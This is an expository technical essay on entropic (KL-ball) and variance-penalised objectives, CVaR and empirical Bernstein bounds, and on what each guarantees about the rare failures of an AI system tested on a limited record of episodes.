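# Entropic and variance-penalised objectives for rare catastrophic failures: what each guarantees from limited data

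## Guarantees about rare failures from limited data

Entropic and variance-penalised objectives, which come from statistics and operations research, are used to judge a system from a finite record of its behaviour. Both start with the average loss in the record and add a margin for what the record may have missed. The entropic objective does this by taking the worst average loss over all probability distributions close to the data, while the variance-penalised objective adds a multiple of the loss's standard deviation. The two margins are nearly equal when data are plentiful, but they differ when the record contains few or no severe failures, as is usual when testing an AI system before release.

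Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a typical evaluation set contains hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployment involves billions of queries a day. A failure that occurs once in a million queries has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 queries, but would occur about a thousand times in a billion queries.

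### The record and its average

An episode is one independent trial of the system, such as a conversation, a task or a run. The record contains T episodes. Each episode ends in an outcome, which has a numerical loss that is larger for worse outcomes. Nobody observes the true probability distribution over outcomes. The expected loss is the average loss under this distribution. If a system's only failure has probability p and severity L, the expected loss is pL.

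The developer instead has the empirical distribution, which gives each outcome the share of the T episodes in which it occurred. Since the episodes are independent, their order carries no information, and these shares contain all the information in the record about the true distribution. The naive estimate replaces the true distribution with the empirical one, which gives the average loss in the record. Choosing whatever has the lowest such average is called sample average approximation in operations research and empirical risk minimisation in machine learning. Bennouna and Van Parys (2021) point out in *Learning and Decision-Making with Data* that no other rule gets closer to the best available decision in the limit of large samples, but they criticise its use on records of finite size.

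Suppose throughout that a system fails with probability 1 in 1,000, each failure has severity 1, every other episode has loss 0, and the developer has T = 1,000 episodes. The expected loss is 0.001. The chance that the record contains no failures is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and in that case the naive estimate is zero. The chance of one failure, which gives exactly the right estimate, is also about 37%. Two failures have a chance of 18%, and three or more have a chance of 8%. The naive estimate is unbiased because it is right on average over all possible records, but the developer sees only one record.

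### Why choosing by the average makes it worse

Suppose the developer has ten candidate systems, all with the failure probability of the example, tests each on its own 1,000 episodes, and picks the one with the lowest average loss. The chance that at least one of the ten has no test failures is about 99%, so the winner's average loss is almost certainly zero, but its expected loss is 0.001, the same as for the other nine. Suppose there is also an eleventh candidate that fails only once in 10,000 episodes on average. It has about a 90% chance of no test failures, but on average 3.7 of the original ten will have none either, and those systems will have the same average loss as the eleventh if it has no failures.

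Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name in decision analysis. Even when every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will disappoint on average, because selection favours options whose errors made them look better than they were. With three alternatives of equal true value and independent, normally distributed estimation errors of standard deviation one, the best-looking alternative falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With thirty such alternatives, the shortfall is about two standard deviations. The effect weakens as the true values move apart, though more slowly than the original article reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give an expected shortfall of 0.54 when neighbouring true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. The original article had given 0.22 and 0.05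 because of an error in the simulation.

In machine learning, the same effect is called overfitting. The alternatives are all the possible settings of a model's parameters, so there are far more than thirty of them, and the error on the training data is lower than the error on new data.

### Predicted loss, disappointment and confidence

The naive estimate should be replaced with one that errs on the high side. The predicted loss is an upper estimate of the expected loss that an objective computes from the record. Disappointment is the event that the true expected loss exceeds the predicted loss. Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, explain why this definition covers only underestimates. Mean squared error, the usual measure of an estimator, penalises overestimates and underestimates alike, but whoever bears the losses suffers much more from an underestimate.

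A guarantee with confidence exponent a is the statement

probability(expected loss > predicted loss) ≤ e^(-a), whatever the true distribution.

An exponent of about 3 allows disappointment with probability 5%, and an exponent of 13.8 allows it with probability one in a million. The guarantee has to hold "whatever the true distribution" because the developer does not know that distribution, and so could not tell whether a bound that held only for some distributions applied to the system. The probability is over possible test records. If the developer repeated the whole test of T episodes many times on the same system, at a = 3 the predicted loss would be too low in no more than 5% of the repetitions. This is different from the probability that a system is dangerous given the one record in hand.

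The naive sample average does badly by this standard. In the running example, it disappoints whenever the record is clean, which happens 37% of the time. Van Parys and colleagues use the central limit theorem to show that it still disappoints about half the time when T is large, because the estimate is about as likely to fall below the truth as above it. More data does shrink the error. With a million episodes in the example, the chance of disappointment is just under 50%, but the estimate is typically off by only about 3% of the expected loss.

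A guarantee therefore needs a margin even when the data show no failures. At a = 3, the predicted loss after 1,000 episodes without a failure must be at least 0.001, because a system with that expected loss produces such a record far more than 5% of the time. Always predicting a loss of 1 would trivially avoid disappointment, so Bennouna and Van Parys fix the guarantee in advance and ask which objective meets it with the smallest margin.

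A guarantee for each system separately does not automatically cover the system the developer chooses. If ten candidates have independent records and each has a 5% probability of disappointing, the probability that at least one disappoints is about 40%, and choosing the lowest predicted loss favours candidates that disappoint. Both papers therefore define a second kind of disappointment, in which the expected loss of the chosen option exceeds its predicted loss.

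### Two meanings of tail risk

"Tail risk" can mean the chance of collecting a misleading record or the chance of a rare, severe loss in an episode. The guarantee just defined covers only the first, which it limits to e^(-a). Raising a from 3 to 13.8 lowers that limit from about 5% to about one in a million, but the guarantee still bounds only the expected loss across episodes.

The system in the running example has the same expected loss as one that loses exactly 0.001 in every episode, so a predicted loss of 0.001 or more is correct for both, at any confidence. The worst episode of the system in the running example, however, is a thousand times as bad. With unlimited data, the developer would know both expected losses exactly, but they would still be equal.

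Whether that difference should matter depends on how the losses are scaled. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of methods that guard against a worst-case distribution, describe the standard decision-maker in their field as averse to ambiguity (not knowing the probabilities) but neutral towards risk (ranking options by expected loss once the probabilities are known). They hold that expected loss is the wrong criterion, even with a known distribution, if improbable events do disproportionate harm. L could be scaled to reflect that harm, so that a catastrophe a million times worse than a nuisance has a million times the loss, and the expectation would then weigh it accordingly. But the developer would need to choose a loss for the catastrophe that they are prepared to trade against nuisances, and many would rather put a separate limit on the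 worst episodes.

The usual measures for such a limit come from finance. Value-at-risk at the worst 1% is the lowest amount that the loss does not exceed in at least 99% of episodes. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst stated fraction of episodes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that CVaR for the worst fraction s is the result of a simple minimisation:

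CVaR = minimum over c of [ c + (1/s) × expected value of max(loss − c, 0) ].

Here c is a trial threshold, the second term counts only the loss above it, and the value-at-risk is a threshold at which the minimum occurs. Rockafellar and Uryasev assume for simplicity that the loss distribution has no jumps, which rules out a loss that is either 0 or 1. Kuhn and colleagues take the formula itself as the definition, and it then works for such losses too. In the running example with s = 0.01, a threshold of 0 gives 0 + 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, and no other threshold does better. This agrees with a direct count, since the worst ten episodes in a thousand contain on average one failure and nine harmless episodes. (The literature is not consistent about the label. What Rockafellar and Uryasev call the 0.95-CVaR is the 0.05-CVaR of Kuhn and colleagues.)

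| System | Expected loss | Value-at-risk, worst 1% | CVaR, worst 1% | CVaR, worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 0.001 in every episode | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Loses 1 in one episode per 1,000 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

Value-at-risk ranks the second system as safer because the failure lies beyond the quantile it uses, but CVaR reverses the order.

A bound on the expected loss gives a crude bound on CVaR. If no loss is negative, the average over the worst fraction s is at most the expected loss divided by s. This bound loosens quickly as s shrinks. If the expected loss is at most 0.003, the CVaR of the worst 1% is at most 0.3, but the bound for the worst 0.1% is 3, which is uninformative when the largest possible loss is 1.

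Switching to CVaR does not remove the danger of a misleading record either. A clean record has an empirical CVaR of zero at every fraction, and even a thousand-episode record with failures in it has only ten episodes from which to estimate the worst 1%. A claim about the loss tail therefore needs a confidence level separate from the tail fraction. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) use different symbols for the two in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*. They filter a language model's candidate responses with a machine-generated toxicity score and use prompts with human ratings to set the cutoff. They prove that, as the number of rated prompts grows, the CVaR of the human-rated harm stays below a chosen target with probability at least 1 − δ. Here β sets the share of outputs counted as the worst, and δ, which corresponds to e^(-a), is the allowed chance that the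 rated prompts lead to a cutoff that misses the target.

### Two working assumptions

Everything before the section on losses with no known maximum rests on two assumptions. One is that the episodes are independent draws from the distribution the system will meet in deployment. Jones and colleagues state the same assumption and note that it can fail because deployment queries may be more likely than test queries to produce failures. Data from a beta test narrow that gap but do not protect against changes over time. Independence also fails if a user finds a way around the system's safeguards and uses it repeatedly.

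Some guarantees don't require a fixed loss distribution. In *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) let an adversary choose the losses as the episodes proceed, and adjust a control setting after each episode so that the CVaR of the incurred losses ends up near a target. The excess over the target shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of episodes. However, with the constants in their theorem and losses between 0 and 1, the bound for the worst 1% drops below the largest possible loss only after about 6.5 million episodes. The bound is therefore uninformative at T = 1,000, although the procedure may well do better than its bound.

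The other assumption is a known maximum loss, which the 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues keeps. In the work of Bennouna and Van Parys, and that of Van Parys and colleagues, it comes from the condition that an episode has only finitely many possible outcomes. Without some such cap, it is impossible to put an upper limit on the expected loss from test results. For example, a failure with probability 1 in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 test episodes. It adds 0.0001 to the expected loss if its severity is 1 and 100 if its severity is one million, but the test results without the failure are the same in both cases.

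## The entropic objective and the direction of the divergence

An entropic objective uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how close a candidate distribution is to the record. This divergence is asymmetric, so measuring from the record to the candidate gives one objective and measuring from the candidate to the record gives another. The two nearly agree when the record contains many failures, but when it contains none, one predicts a loss of zero and the other adds a margin.

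### Kullback-Leibler divergence

For two distributions P and Q over the same finite list of outcomes,

KL(P, Q) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome) × log( P(outcome) / Q(outcome) ),

with natural logarithms. An outcome with probability zero under P adds nothing to the sum. An outcome with positive probability under P and zero probability under Q makes the divergence infinite. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if P and Q are the same.

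Suppose that one of the 1,000 episodes in the record was a failure, and let Q be a candidate for the true distribution with a failure probability of 0.003. Writing "data" for the empirical distribution,

KL(data, Q) = 0.001 × log(0.001/0.003) + 0.999 × log(0.999/0.997) = 0.0009

KL(Q, data) = 0.003 × log(0.003/0.001) + 0.997 × log(0.997/0.999) = 0.0013.

With a limit of 0.001, Q counts as close to the data in the first calculation but not in the second. If the record has no failures, KL(data, Q) is log(1/0.997), or about 0.003, while KL(Q, data) is infinite because Q still gives failures a positive probability.

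The *data-first ball* of radius r is the set of distributions Q with KL(data, Q) at most r. The *candidate-first ball* of radius r is the set of distributions Q with KL(Q, data) at most r. Each ball's entropic objective is the highest expected loss over the distributions in that ball.

### The candidate-first ball

A distribution in the candidate-first ball can make observed outcomes more or less common, but it cannot include an outcome that the record lacks. Finding the worst such distribution seems to require a search over the probability of every observed outcome. In fact, a search over a single number is enough. Kuhn and colleagues give a formula by Donsker and Varadhan, which implies that for any bounded function f of the outcome,

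average of f under Q ≤ KL(Q, data) + log( average of exp(f) in the data ).

Let f be the loss multiplied by a positive number α. Since KL(Q, data) is at most r, dividing by α gives an upper bound on the expected loss under every Q in the ball. The bound holds for every α, so the smallest of these bounds holds too, and it turns out to be exact:

candidate-first predicted loss = minimum over α > 0 of (1/α) × [ log( average of exp(α × loss) in the data ) + r ].

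The distribution that reaches this value is an exponential tilt of the data. It multiplies the share of each observed outcome by exp(α × loss) and rescales the shares to sum to one, with α just large enough for the divergence to equal r. For the record with one failure of severity 1 and r = 0.003, α is about 1.47. The tilt raises the failure's share from 0.001 to 0.0043, which is also the predicted loss. A larger radius allows a stronger tilt until all the weight is on the largest observed loss. Here that happens at r = log(1000), or about 6.9, and the predicted loss stays at 1 for any larger r.

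### Entropic risk and entropic value-at-risk

The exponential average in this formula has a longer history as a way of describing dislike of risk. With α fixed and r left out, it is the entropic risk measure:

entropic risk = (1/α) × log( expected value of exp(α × loss) ).

Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, explain the entropic risk as a certainty equivalent. Someone whose displeasure at a loss grows as exp(α × loss) would be indifferent between the uncertain loss and a certain loss equal to the entropic risk. Economists call this exponential utility, or constant absolute risk aversion. Machine-learning researchers call the same objective tilted empirical risk minimisation, in which the exponential gives more weight to the training examples with the largest losses.

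As α approaches zero, entropic risk approaches the expected loss, and as α grows it approaches the largest loss that has positive probability. In the running example, the expected loss is 0.001, and entropic risk is 0.0017 at α = 1, 0.027 at α = 5 and 0.31 at α = 10. These figures use the true distribution, so they do not account for sampling error.

An equivalent form of entropic risk is the highest value, over all distributions Q, of the expected loss under Q minus KL(Q, P)/α, where P is the true distribution. A price on divergence thus replaces the hard limit of a ball. (The KL penalty that keeps a language model near a reference model during training has a similar form.)

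Choosing α by minimisation, with r = log(1/β), gives the *entropic value-at-risk* at level β. Delbaen (2015), in *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"*, credits Amir Ahmadi-Javid with introducing it. One way to derive it starts from Chernoff's inequality, by which the probability of a loss of x or more is at most exp(−αx) times the expected value of exp(α × loss). Setting this bound equal to β and solving for x gives

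x = (1/α) × [ log( expected value of exp(α × loss) ) + log(1/β) ],

and the smallest such x over all α is the entropic value-at-risk. The formula is the candidate-first one with the true distribution in place of the data, and *Entropic Risk-Averse Generalized Momentum Methods* (2022) traces the name to this link with relative entropy, another term for KL divergence.

Entropic value-at-risk is never below CVaR at the same level, and so never below ordinary value-at-risk. For example, CVaR for the worst 1% is the expected loss under a distribution that makes the worst 1% of episodes a hundred times as common and drops the rest. That distribution has a divergence of log(100) from the original, so it lies in the ball, and the worst case over the ball is at least as bad. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024), a survey of tail-risk measures in planning and control, adds that entropic value-at-risk rises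 to the largest possible loss as β approaches zero.

The bound can be loose when failures are rare. In the running example, CVaR for the worst 1% is 0.1, but entropic value-at-risk at the same level is 0.75. CVaR limits the factor by which any episode's probability can increase to 100. The KL limit restricts only the average logarithm of that factor, so the exponential tilt can make the failure about 750 times as common within the same radius. At the 0.1% level, both measures equal 1.

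All this assumes a known distribution. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) calls it a "blind spot" that entropic value-at-risk, at every level, ignores the loss in any state to which the reference distribution gives zero probability. If the reference distribution is a record without failures, the severity of a failure has no effect on the result, even if β is lowered from 1% to one in a million.

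### The data-first ball

The data-first ball can be described in terms of likelihood, the probability that a distribution Q would produce exactly the recorded sequence of episodes. The empirical distribution has the highest likelihood, and T × KL(data, Q) is the logarithm of its likelihood minus the logarithm of Q's. A ball of radius a/T therefore contains every distribution whose likelihood is at least e^(-a) times the highest. At a = 3, the record must be at least a twentieth as likely under Q as under the empirical distribution. Kuhn and colleagues call the ball the likelihood ambiguity set for this reason. A distribution with some probability of failure can easily produce a record without one, so such distributions belong in the ball.

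With the reverse divergence, exp(−T × KL(Q, data)) is roughly the probability that T episodes drawn at random from the record would have the outcome shares of Q. If the record contains no failures, no number of draws will produce one.

The data-first objective also reduces to a search over one number. Bennouna and Van Parys give the formula, which in words is

data-first predicted loss = minimum over u of [ u − e^(-r) × geometric mean of (u − loss) over the record ],

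where u must be at least the largest possible loss. The geometric mean is the exponential of the average logarithm, so logarithms of u − loss take the place of the exponentials in the candidate-first formula.

To see why it is an upper bound, call u − loss the headroom of an outcome. The average headroom under Q is a probability-weighted sum over all outcomes, and dropping the unobserved ones cannot raise it because no headroom is negative. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, the remaining sum is at least exp(−KL(data, Q)) times the geometric mean of the headroom in the record. Since KL(data, Q) is at most r, the expected loss under Q is at most the bracketed expression.

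The condition on u depends on the largest possible loss, whether or not that loss has occurred. The worst distribution in the ball multiplies each observed outcome's share of the record by a number proportional to 1/(u − loss). If the resulting probabilities add up to less than one, the remainder goes to the worst possible outcome.

Suppose the largest possible loss is 1 and the record contains 999 harmless episodes and one near miss with a loss of 0.5. At r = 0.003, the worst distribution in the data-first ball doubles the near miss's probability to 0.002 and assigns probability 0.0027 to a loss of 1, which has never occurred, so the predicted loss is 0.0037. The candidate-first objective can only raise the near miss's probability, and its predicted loss is 0.0022.

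The data-first worst case does not always put probability on unseen outcomes. If the record contains ten or more such near misses, the worst distribution makes near misses more common and puts no probability on a loss of 1, because adding probability to near misses raises the expected loss more for the same divergence. The ball still contains distributions with some probability of a loss of 1, and the predicted loss is at least as large as the expected loss under each of them.

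### A record with no failures

In a clean record every loss is zero, so the average of exp(α × loss) is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The candidate-first formula then reduces to minimising r/α over all α. Since r/α approaches zero as α grows, the predicted loss is zero at every radius r.

In the data-first formula, every headroom equals u, and the expression is u × (1 − e^(-r)). It is smallest when u equals the largest possible loss L, so the predicted loss is

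(1 − e^(-r)) × L.

The same result follows from a special case in Van Parys and colleagues. If every episode had the same outcome, the data-first ball contains exactly the distributions in which that outcome has probability at least e^(-r). The remaining probability, at most 1 − e^(-r), can all go to the worst possible outcome. With 1,000 clean episodes and a = 3, r = a/T = 0.003, and the predicted loss is 0.0030 × L.

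For a clean record, no objective that meets the guarantee can predict less than the data-first objective. The earlier minimum of 0.001 for a clean record of 1,000 episodes came from a single system, but the same argument applies to every system that produces a clean record with a probability above e^(-a). These include systems with failure probabilities up to just below 1 − e^(-a/T). At a = 3 and L = 1, this raises the minimum to 0.0030, which is exactly what the data-first objective predicts.

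The candidate-first objective violates the guarantee at every radius, because any system that can fail disappoints whenever its record is clean. With a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, the record is clean 90% of the time, and the probability of disappointment approaches 100% as failures become rarer.

The table gives the predicted losses for a loss that is either 0 or 1, with T = 1,000 and r = 0.003.

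| Failures in the record | Average loss | Candidate-first predicted loss | Data-first predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0030 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0043 | 0.0057 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.0186 | 0.0198 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.1240 | 0.1248 |

After a single failure, the candidate-first prediction is positive but still slightly too low. A system with a failure probability of 0.0044 has at most one failure in 1,000 episodes about 6.6% of the time. Its expected loss exceeds the prediction in all of those records, which is more often than the 5% allowed by the guarantee at a = 3. By 100 failures, the two predictions differ by less than 1%.

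### Which ball the literature uses

Van Parys and colleagues say that the literature on distributionally robust optimisation has often used the candidate-first objective, while the data-first one had received little study. Their optimality theorem, however, concerns the data-first ball. They object to the candidate-first ball because an outcome can have positive probability without appearing in a finite record, so the ball may leave out many distributions that could have generated the data.

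Researchers use the name "Kullback-Leibler" for both balls. In their survey, Kuhn and colleagues use "Kullback-Leibler ambiguity set" for the candidate-first ball, while Bennouna and Van Parys use "KL" for the data-first one. Specialists have also classified the same paper differently. Van Parys and colleagues list a paper by Wang, Glynn and Ye among those that use the candidate-first ball, but Kuhn and colleagues, whose later survey shares an author with that work by Van Parys and colleagues, credit the same paper with introducing the data-first ball to the field. For a claim about rare failures, the order of the two arguments in the definition matters more than the name. A simple way to check which ball is used is to calculate the objective's value for a record in which every loss is zero.

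Convenience may explain some of the preference for the candidate-first form. Its formula needs only an average of exponentials of the observed losses, which is easy to compute. The data-first formula also needs the largest possible loss, and after a clean record the predicted loss is proportional to it. Sadana and colleagues reject both balls for their problem, in which insurance losses have no upper limit. They argue that the candidate-first ball leaves out the extreme events that matter most, and that the data-first ball gives an infinite worst-case loss.

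### Dislike of risk and allowance for sampling error

The entropic form has two uses, which correspond to the two meanings of tail risk. A fixed α, or a fixed level β, expresses how much the developer dislikes severe losses. A radius near a/T allows for the chance that the record is misleading, and it shrinks as the record grows. Entropic value-at-risk for the worst 1% uses a radius of log(100), or about 4.6, for any T, whereas the radius for sampling error at a = 3 and T = 1,000 is 0.003.

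For a loss that is either 0 or L, the data-first objective with r = a/T meets the guarantee at every T. Suppose the failure probability is p. By Chernoff's inequality, for any x below p, the chance that failures make up a share x or less of the record is at most exp(−T × KL(x, p)), where KL(x, p) is the divergence between the two-outcome distributions with failure probabilities x and p. Disappointment requires a share low enough for KL(x, p) to exceed r, so its probability is at most e^(-rT) = e^(-a). The data come first in the divergence because the bound concerns the probability of a record given a system. With more than two outcomes, the finite-sample bound of Van Parys and colleagues is weaker.

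Neither use can replace the other. The entropic risk of a clean record of 1,000 episodes is zero at any α. With a million episodes and 1,000 failures, the entropic risk at α = 5 is 0.027, far above the expected loss of 0.001, and more data will not reduce it. The data-first objective at a = 3 gives 0.0030 for the clean record and about 0.0011 for the million-episode record. The second value is close to the expected loss but includes no extra weight for severity.

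A developer who wants both can take the worst entropic risk over the data-first ball. After 1,000 clean episodes, with a largest possible loss of 1, the ball allows a failure probability of up to 0.0030. The worst entropic risk at α = 5 is 0.073, while the true value in the running example is 0.027. Sadana and colleagues also minimise a worst-case entropic risk, but over a different set of distributions, in which each observed scenario can shift by a limited distance.

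### Entropic risk estimated from data

The usual estimate of entropic risk replaces the true distribution with the data:

estimated entropic risk = (1/α) × log( average of exp(α × loss) in the data ).

The average inside the logarithm is unbiased, but the logarithm is concave, so it flattens as the average grows. When a record has too many severe losses, the average is too high, and this raises the estimate by less than an average too low by the same amount would lower it. By Jensen's inequality, the estimate is below the true entropic risk on average, unless the loss is constant.

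In the running example, the true entropic risk at α = 10 is 0.31. A record of 1,000 episodes gives an estimate of 0 if it has no failures, 0.31 if it has one and 0.38 if it has two. The average estimate over all possible records is 0.22, about 30% too low, even though the average loss in the same records is unbiased.

Estimates from limited data can understate the entropic risk even when there are no rare failures. Sadana and colleagues consider an insurer whose losses follow a Gamma distribution with shape 10 and scale 0.24. The lowest premium that an insurer with risk aversion α would accept equals the entropic risk of the loss, which has an exact formula for this distribution. The premium rises from the mean loss of 2.4 for an insurer indifferent to risk to about 3.3 at α = 2. Sadana and colleagues drew samples of 50, 100, 200 and 500 losses, repeated each experiment 10,000 times, and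 compared the estimates with the exact values. For the more risk-averse insurers, the estimates were substantially too low, even with 500 losses.

The exponential of the loss, exp(α × loss), has an especially heavy tail, although the Gamma distribution of the loss does not. At α = 2, the standard deviation of this exponential is about 14,000 times its mean, and the mean depends heavily on very large losses that a sample of 500 will almost never contain.

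To correct the bias, they first fit a distribution to the observed losses, then draw many artificial samples from it, each as large as the original, and estimate the entropic risk from each one. Since the fitted distribution is known, so is its entropic risk, and the median amount by which the artificial estimates fall below it is what the bias would be if the fit were right. They add this amount to the original estimate.

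The result depends on the fit. Resampling the observed losses, which is the ordinary bootstrap, still gives too low an estimate because the resamples lack the same extreme losses as the data. A mixture of normal distributions fitted by maximum likelihood also falls short. Sadana and colleagues therefore propose two other ways to fit the mixture:

- **Matching the entropic risk.** They split the data into groups, estimate the entropic risk in each group, and adjust the mixture until groups drawn from it show a similar spread of estimates.
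- **Matching the extremes.** They fit one part of the mixture to the largest loss in each group. This takes much less computation.

In a test with 10,000 losses per sample and α = 3, the standard estimators substantially underestimated the risk of the two most volatile of three projects. Leave-one-out cross-validation gave estimates that were too high on average but below the true value in more than 75% of samples. Matching the entropic risk removed much of the bias, while matching the extremes tended to overestimate the risk.

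These corrections are designed to give an estimate that is too low about half the time, rather than with probability at most e^(-a). They also need some variation in the losses to extrapolate from. If every recorded loss is zero, the fitted distribution is a single point at zero, and the correction is zero too.

Other measures of the loss tail have a similar problem. Pitera and Schmidt (2022), in *Estimating and Backtesting Risk Under Heavy Tails*, found that the usual estimates of value-at-risk and expected shortfall (another name for CVaR) systematically understate the capital needed to cover losses. This happened even with independent observations and light tails, and it was worse with heavy tails, small samples and high confidence levels. For normally distributed losses, replacing the normal quantile with a slightly larger one from Student's t-distribution corrects value-at-risk exactly.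 With 50 observations, the correction puts the 1% value-at-risk 2.43 estimated standard deviations from the mean instead of 2.33. The correction is this small only because the mean and standard deviation determine the tail of a normal distribution, and both can be estimated from ordinary observations.

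## The variance-penalised objective and how it approximates the entropic one

The variance-penalised objective needs no search over distributions. It takes the average loss in the record and adds a multiple of the standard deviation:

variance-penalised predicted loss = average loss + √( (2a/T) × sample variance ).

The sample variance is the average squared distance of the recorded losses from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. At a = 3 and T = 1,000, the margin is 0.077 standard deviations. If the record has one failure of severity 1, the standard deviation is 0.032 and the predicted loss is 0.0034. If the record has no failures, the variance is zero, so the margin and the predicted loss are also zero.

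Bennouna and Van Parys trace the idea to Harry Markowitz's 1952 work on portfolio selection. Markowitz used the variance to express dislike of risk, whereas the penalty here allows for sampling error. The average of T independent losses has a standard deviation 1/√T times that of a single loss, so the penalty is proportional to √(variance/T).

### The bound of Maurer and Pontil

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, brought the penalty into machine learning. They start from two older inequalities for losses between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(a/(2T)), which is 0.039 at a = 3 and T = 1,000, and it is the same for every system. Bennett's inequality gives

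√( (2a/T) × true variance ) + a/(3T),

which is only 0.0034 for the running example, because a loss that is almost always zero has a small variance. The drawback is that the developer does not know the true variance. Maurer and Pontil replace it with the sample variance and prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(-a),

expected loss ≤ average loss + √( (2a/T) × sample variance ) + 7a/(3(T − 1)).

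(Their sample variance divides by T − 1 instead of T, which makes little difference here.)

The last term covers two sources of error that the penalty does not, and the proof splits its coefficient between them as 1/3 and 2. The 1/3 comes from Bennett's inequality, which has a remainder of a/(3T) even when the variance is known. The 2 comes from estimating the standard deviation. Maurer and Pontil show that the true standard deviation exceeds the sample one by more than √(2a/(T − 1)) with probability at most e^(-a). Multiplying this shortfall by the penalty's factor √(2a/T) gives about 2a/T. Each of the two steps fails with probability at most e^(-a), so the total failure probability is at most 2e^(-a).

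The second gap is the serious one for rare failures. After 1,000 clean episodes the sample standard deviation is zero, but at a = 3 the inequality still allows a true standard deviation of 0.077, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 0.006. (The exact limit for a clean record is 0.003, so the inequality is loose by a factor of two.)

To lower the probability of disappointment from 2e^(-a) to e^(-a), a must rise by log 2, from 3 to 3.69. The bound is then 0.0086 for a clean record of 1,000 episodes and 0.0123 for a record with one failure, compared with 0.0030 and 0.0057 for the data-first objective. For the record with one failure, the last term makes up about 70% of the bound. If losses range from 0 to L, this term is multiplied by L, so the developer must know the largest possible loss, as with the data-first objective. The penalty alone does not require L.

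Later work has tightened the constants. *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2024) points out that splitting the allowed probability equally between the two steps makes the margin about 11% longer than necessary at the 5% level, even in very large samples. Giving most of that probability to the first step removes this excess as T grows.

Maurer and Pontil also extend the bound to the choice among N systems. They replace log(2/δ) with log(2N/δ) so that the bound holds for all N at once, where δ is the allowed probability that it fails for any of them. With ten systems and δ = 5%, the logarithm rises from 3.7 to 6.0, and the bound for a system with no failures in 1,000 episodes rises from 0.0086 to 0.0140.

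They then suggest choosing the candidate with the lowest penalised loss. They ask why, if two candidates have the same average loss, the one with the higher variance should be rejected, when its average is as likely to be too high as too low. They answer that penalising variance can make the choice improve faster with more data. If some best candidate has zero variance, the expected loss of the chosen system approaches the best available one at a rate of 1/T, while in an example they give, choosing by the average alone can do no better than 1/√T.

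### The penalty as a worst case

The formula usually equals a worst case over a ball of distributions around the data, even though it involves no alternative distributions. Each distribution in the ball gives every recorded episode the probability (1 + t)/T instead of 1/T, where t is the relative change for that episode. The changes must average to zero so that the probabilities still add up to one. The chi-squared divergence of the new distribution from the data is half the average of t², and the chi-squared ball of radius a/T contains every distribution whose divergence is at most a/T. Like the candidate-first ball, it contains only reweightings of observed outcomes.

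The expected loss under the new distribution is

average loss + average of [ t × (loss − average loss) ].

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the second part is at most the square root of the average of t², multiplied by the standard deviation. Inside the ball the first of these factors is at most √(2a/T), so the expected loss cannot exceed the variance-penalised predicted loss. It reaches that value when

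t = √(2a/T) × (loss − average loss) / standard deviation.

The worst distribution therefore changes each episode's probability in proportion to how far its loss lies from the average, raising it for losses above the average and lowering it for losses below. In the record with one failure, the failure's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.0034.

This works only if no probability becomes negative, so 1 + t must be at least zero in every episode. The episode with the smallest loss has the lowest t, which gives the condition

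√(2a/T) ≤ standard deviation / (average loss − smallest loss).

Duchi and Namkoong (2016) derive the identity and its condition this way in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*. Bennouna and Van Parys state the same identity for sufficiently large T, but their printed inequality has a sign error and, taken literally, would require T to be small.

The condition is easy to meet when failures are rare. For a loss of 0 or L with a share q of failures, the right-hand side is √((1 − q)/q), which is large when q is small. At a = 3 and T = 1,000, the condition holds whenever the record contains at least six successes. Duchi and Namkoong's general theorem, which covers any bounded loss, is much less favourable here than this direct check, because it would need about 44,000 episodes of the running example to guarantee equality with high probability.

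If the condition fails, the ball gives a lower value than the penalty. Duchi and Namkoong show that the difference is at most 2a/T times the range of the loss. *Distributionally Robust Submodular Maximization* (Staib, Wilder and Jegelka, 2018) studies how to choose a set of items with diminishing returns, and derives the ball's exact value even when the condition fails. The worst distribution then gives zero probability to the episodes with the lowest losses and reweights only the rest.

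### When the penalty prefers the worse system

Suppose system A loses 1 in every episode, while system B loses 1 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest. B is never worse than A. Suppose also that the test records show exactly these shares. A has no variance, so its predicted loss is 1. B has an average loss of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so its predicted loss is

0.9 + 0.3 × √(2a/T).

This exceeds 1 when √(2a/T) is greater than 1/3, i.e. when T is below 18a. At a = 3, the penalised objective ranks A above B for any record shorter than 54 episodes. With 20 episodes, B's predicted loss is 1.06, although the loss in any episode is at most 1.

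The identity also breaks down at the threshold of 1/3, because B's standard deviation divided by the gap between its average and smallest loss is 0.3/0.9. With 20 episodes, the formula for t would give B's successes a total probability of −0.06 and its failures 1.06. The chi-squared ball excludes these values because they don't form a valid distribution. The worst case for B within the ball is a loss of 1 in every episode, so B ties with A in short records and beats it in longer ones.

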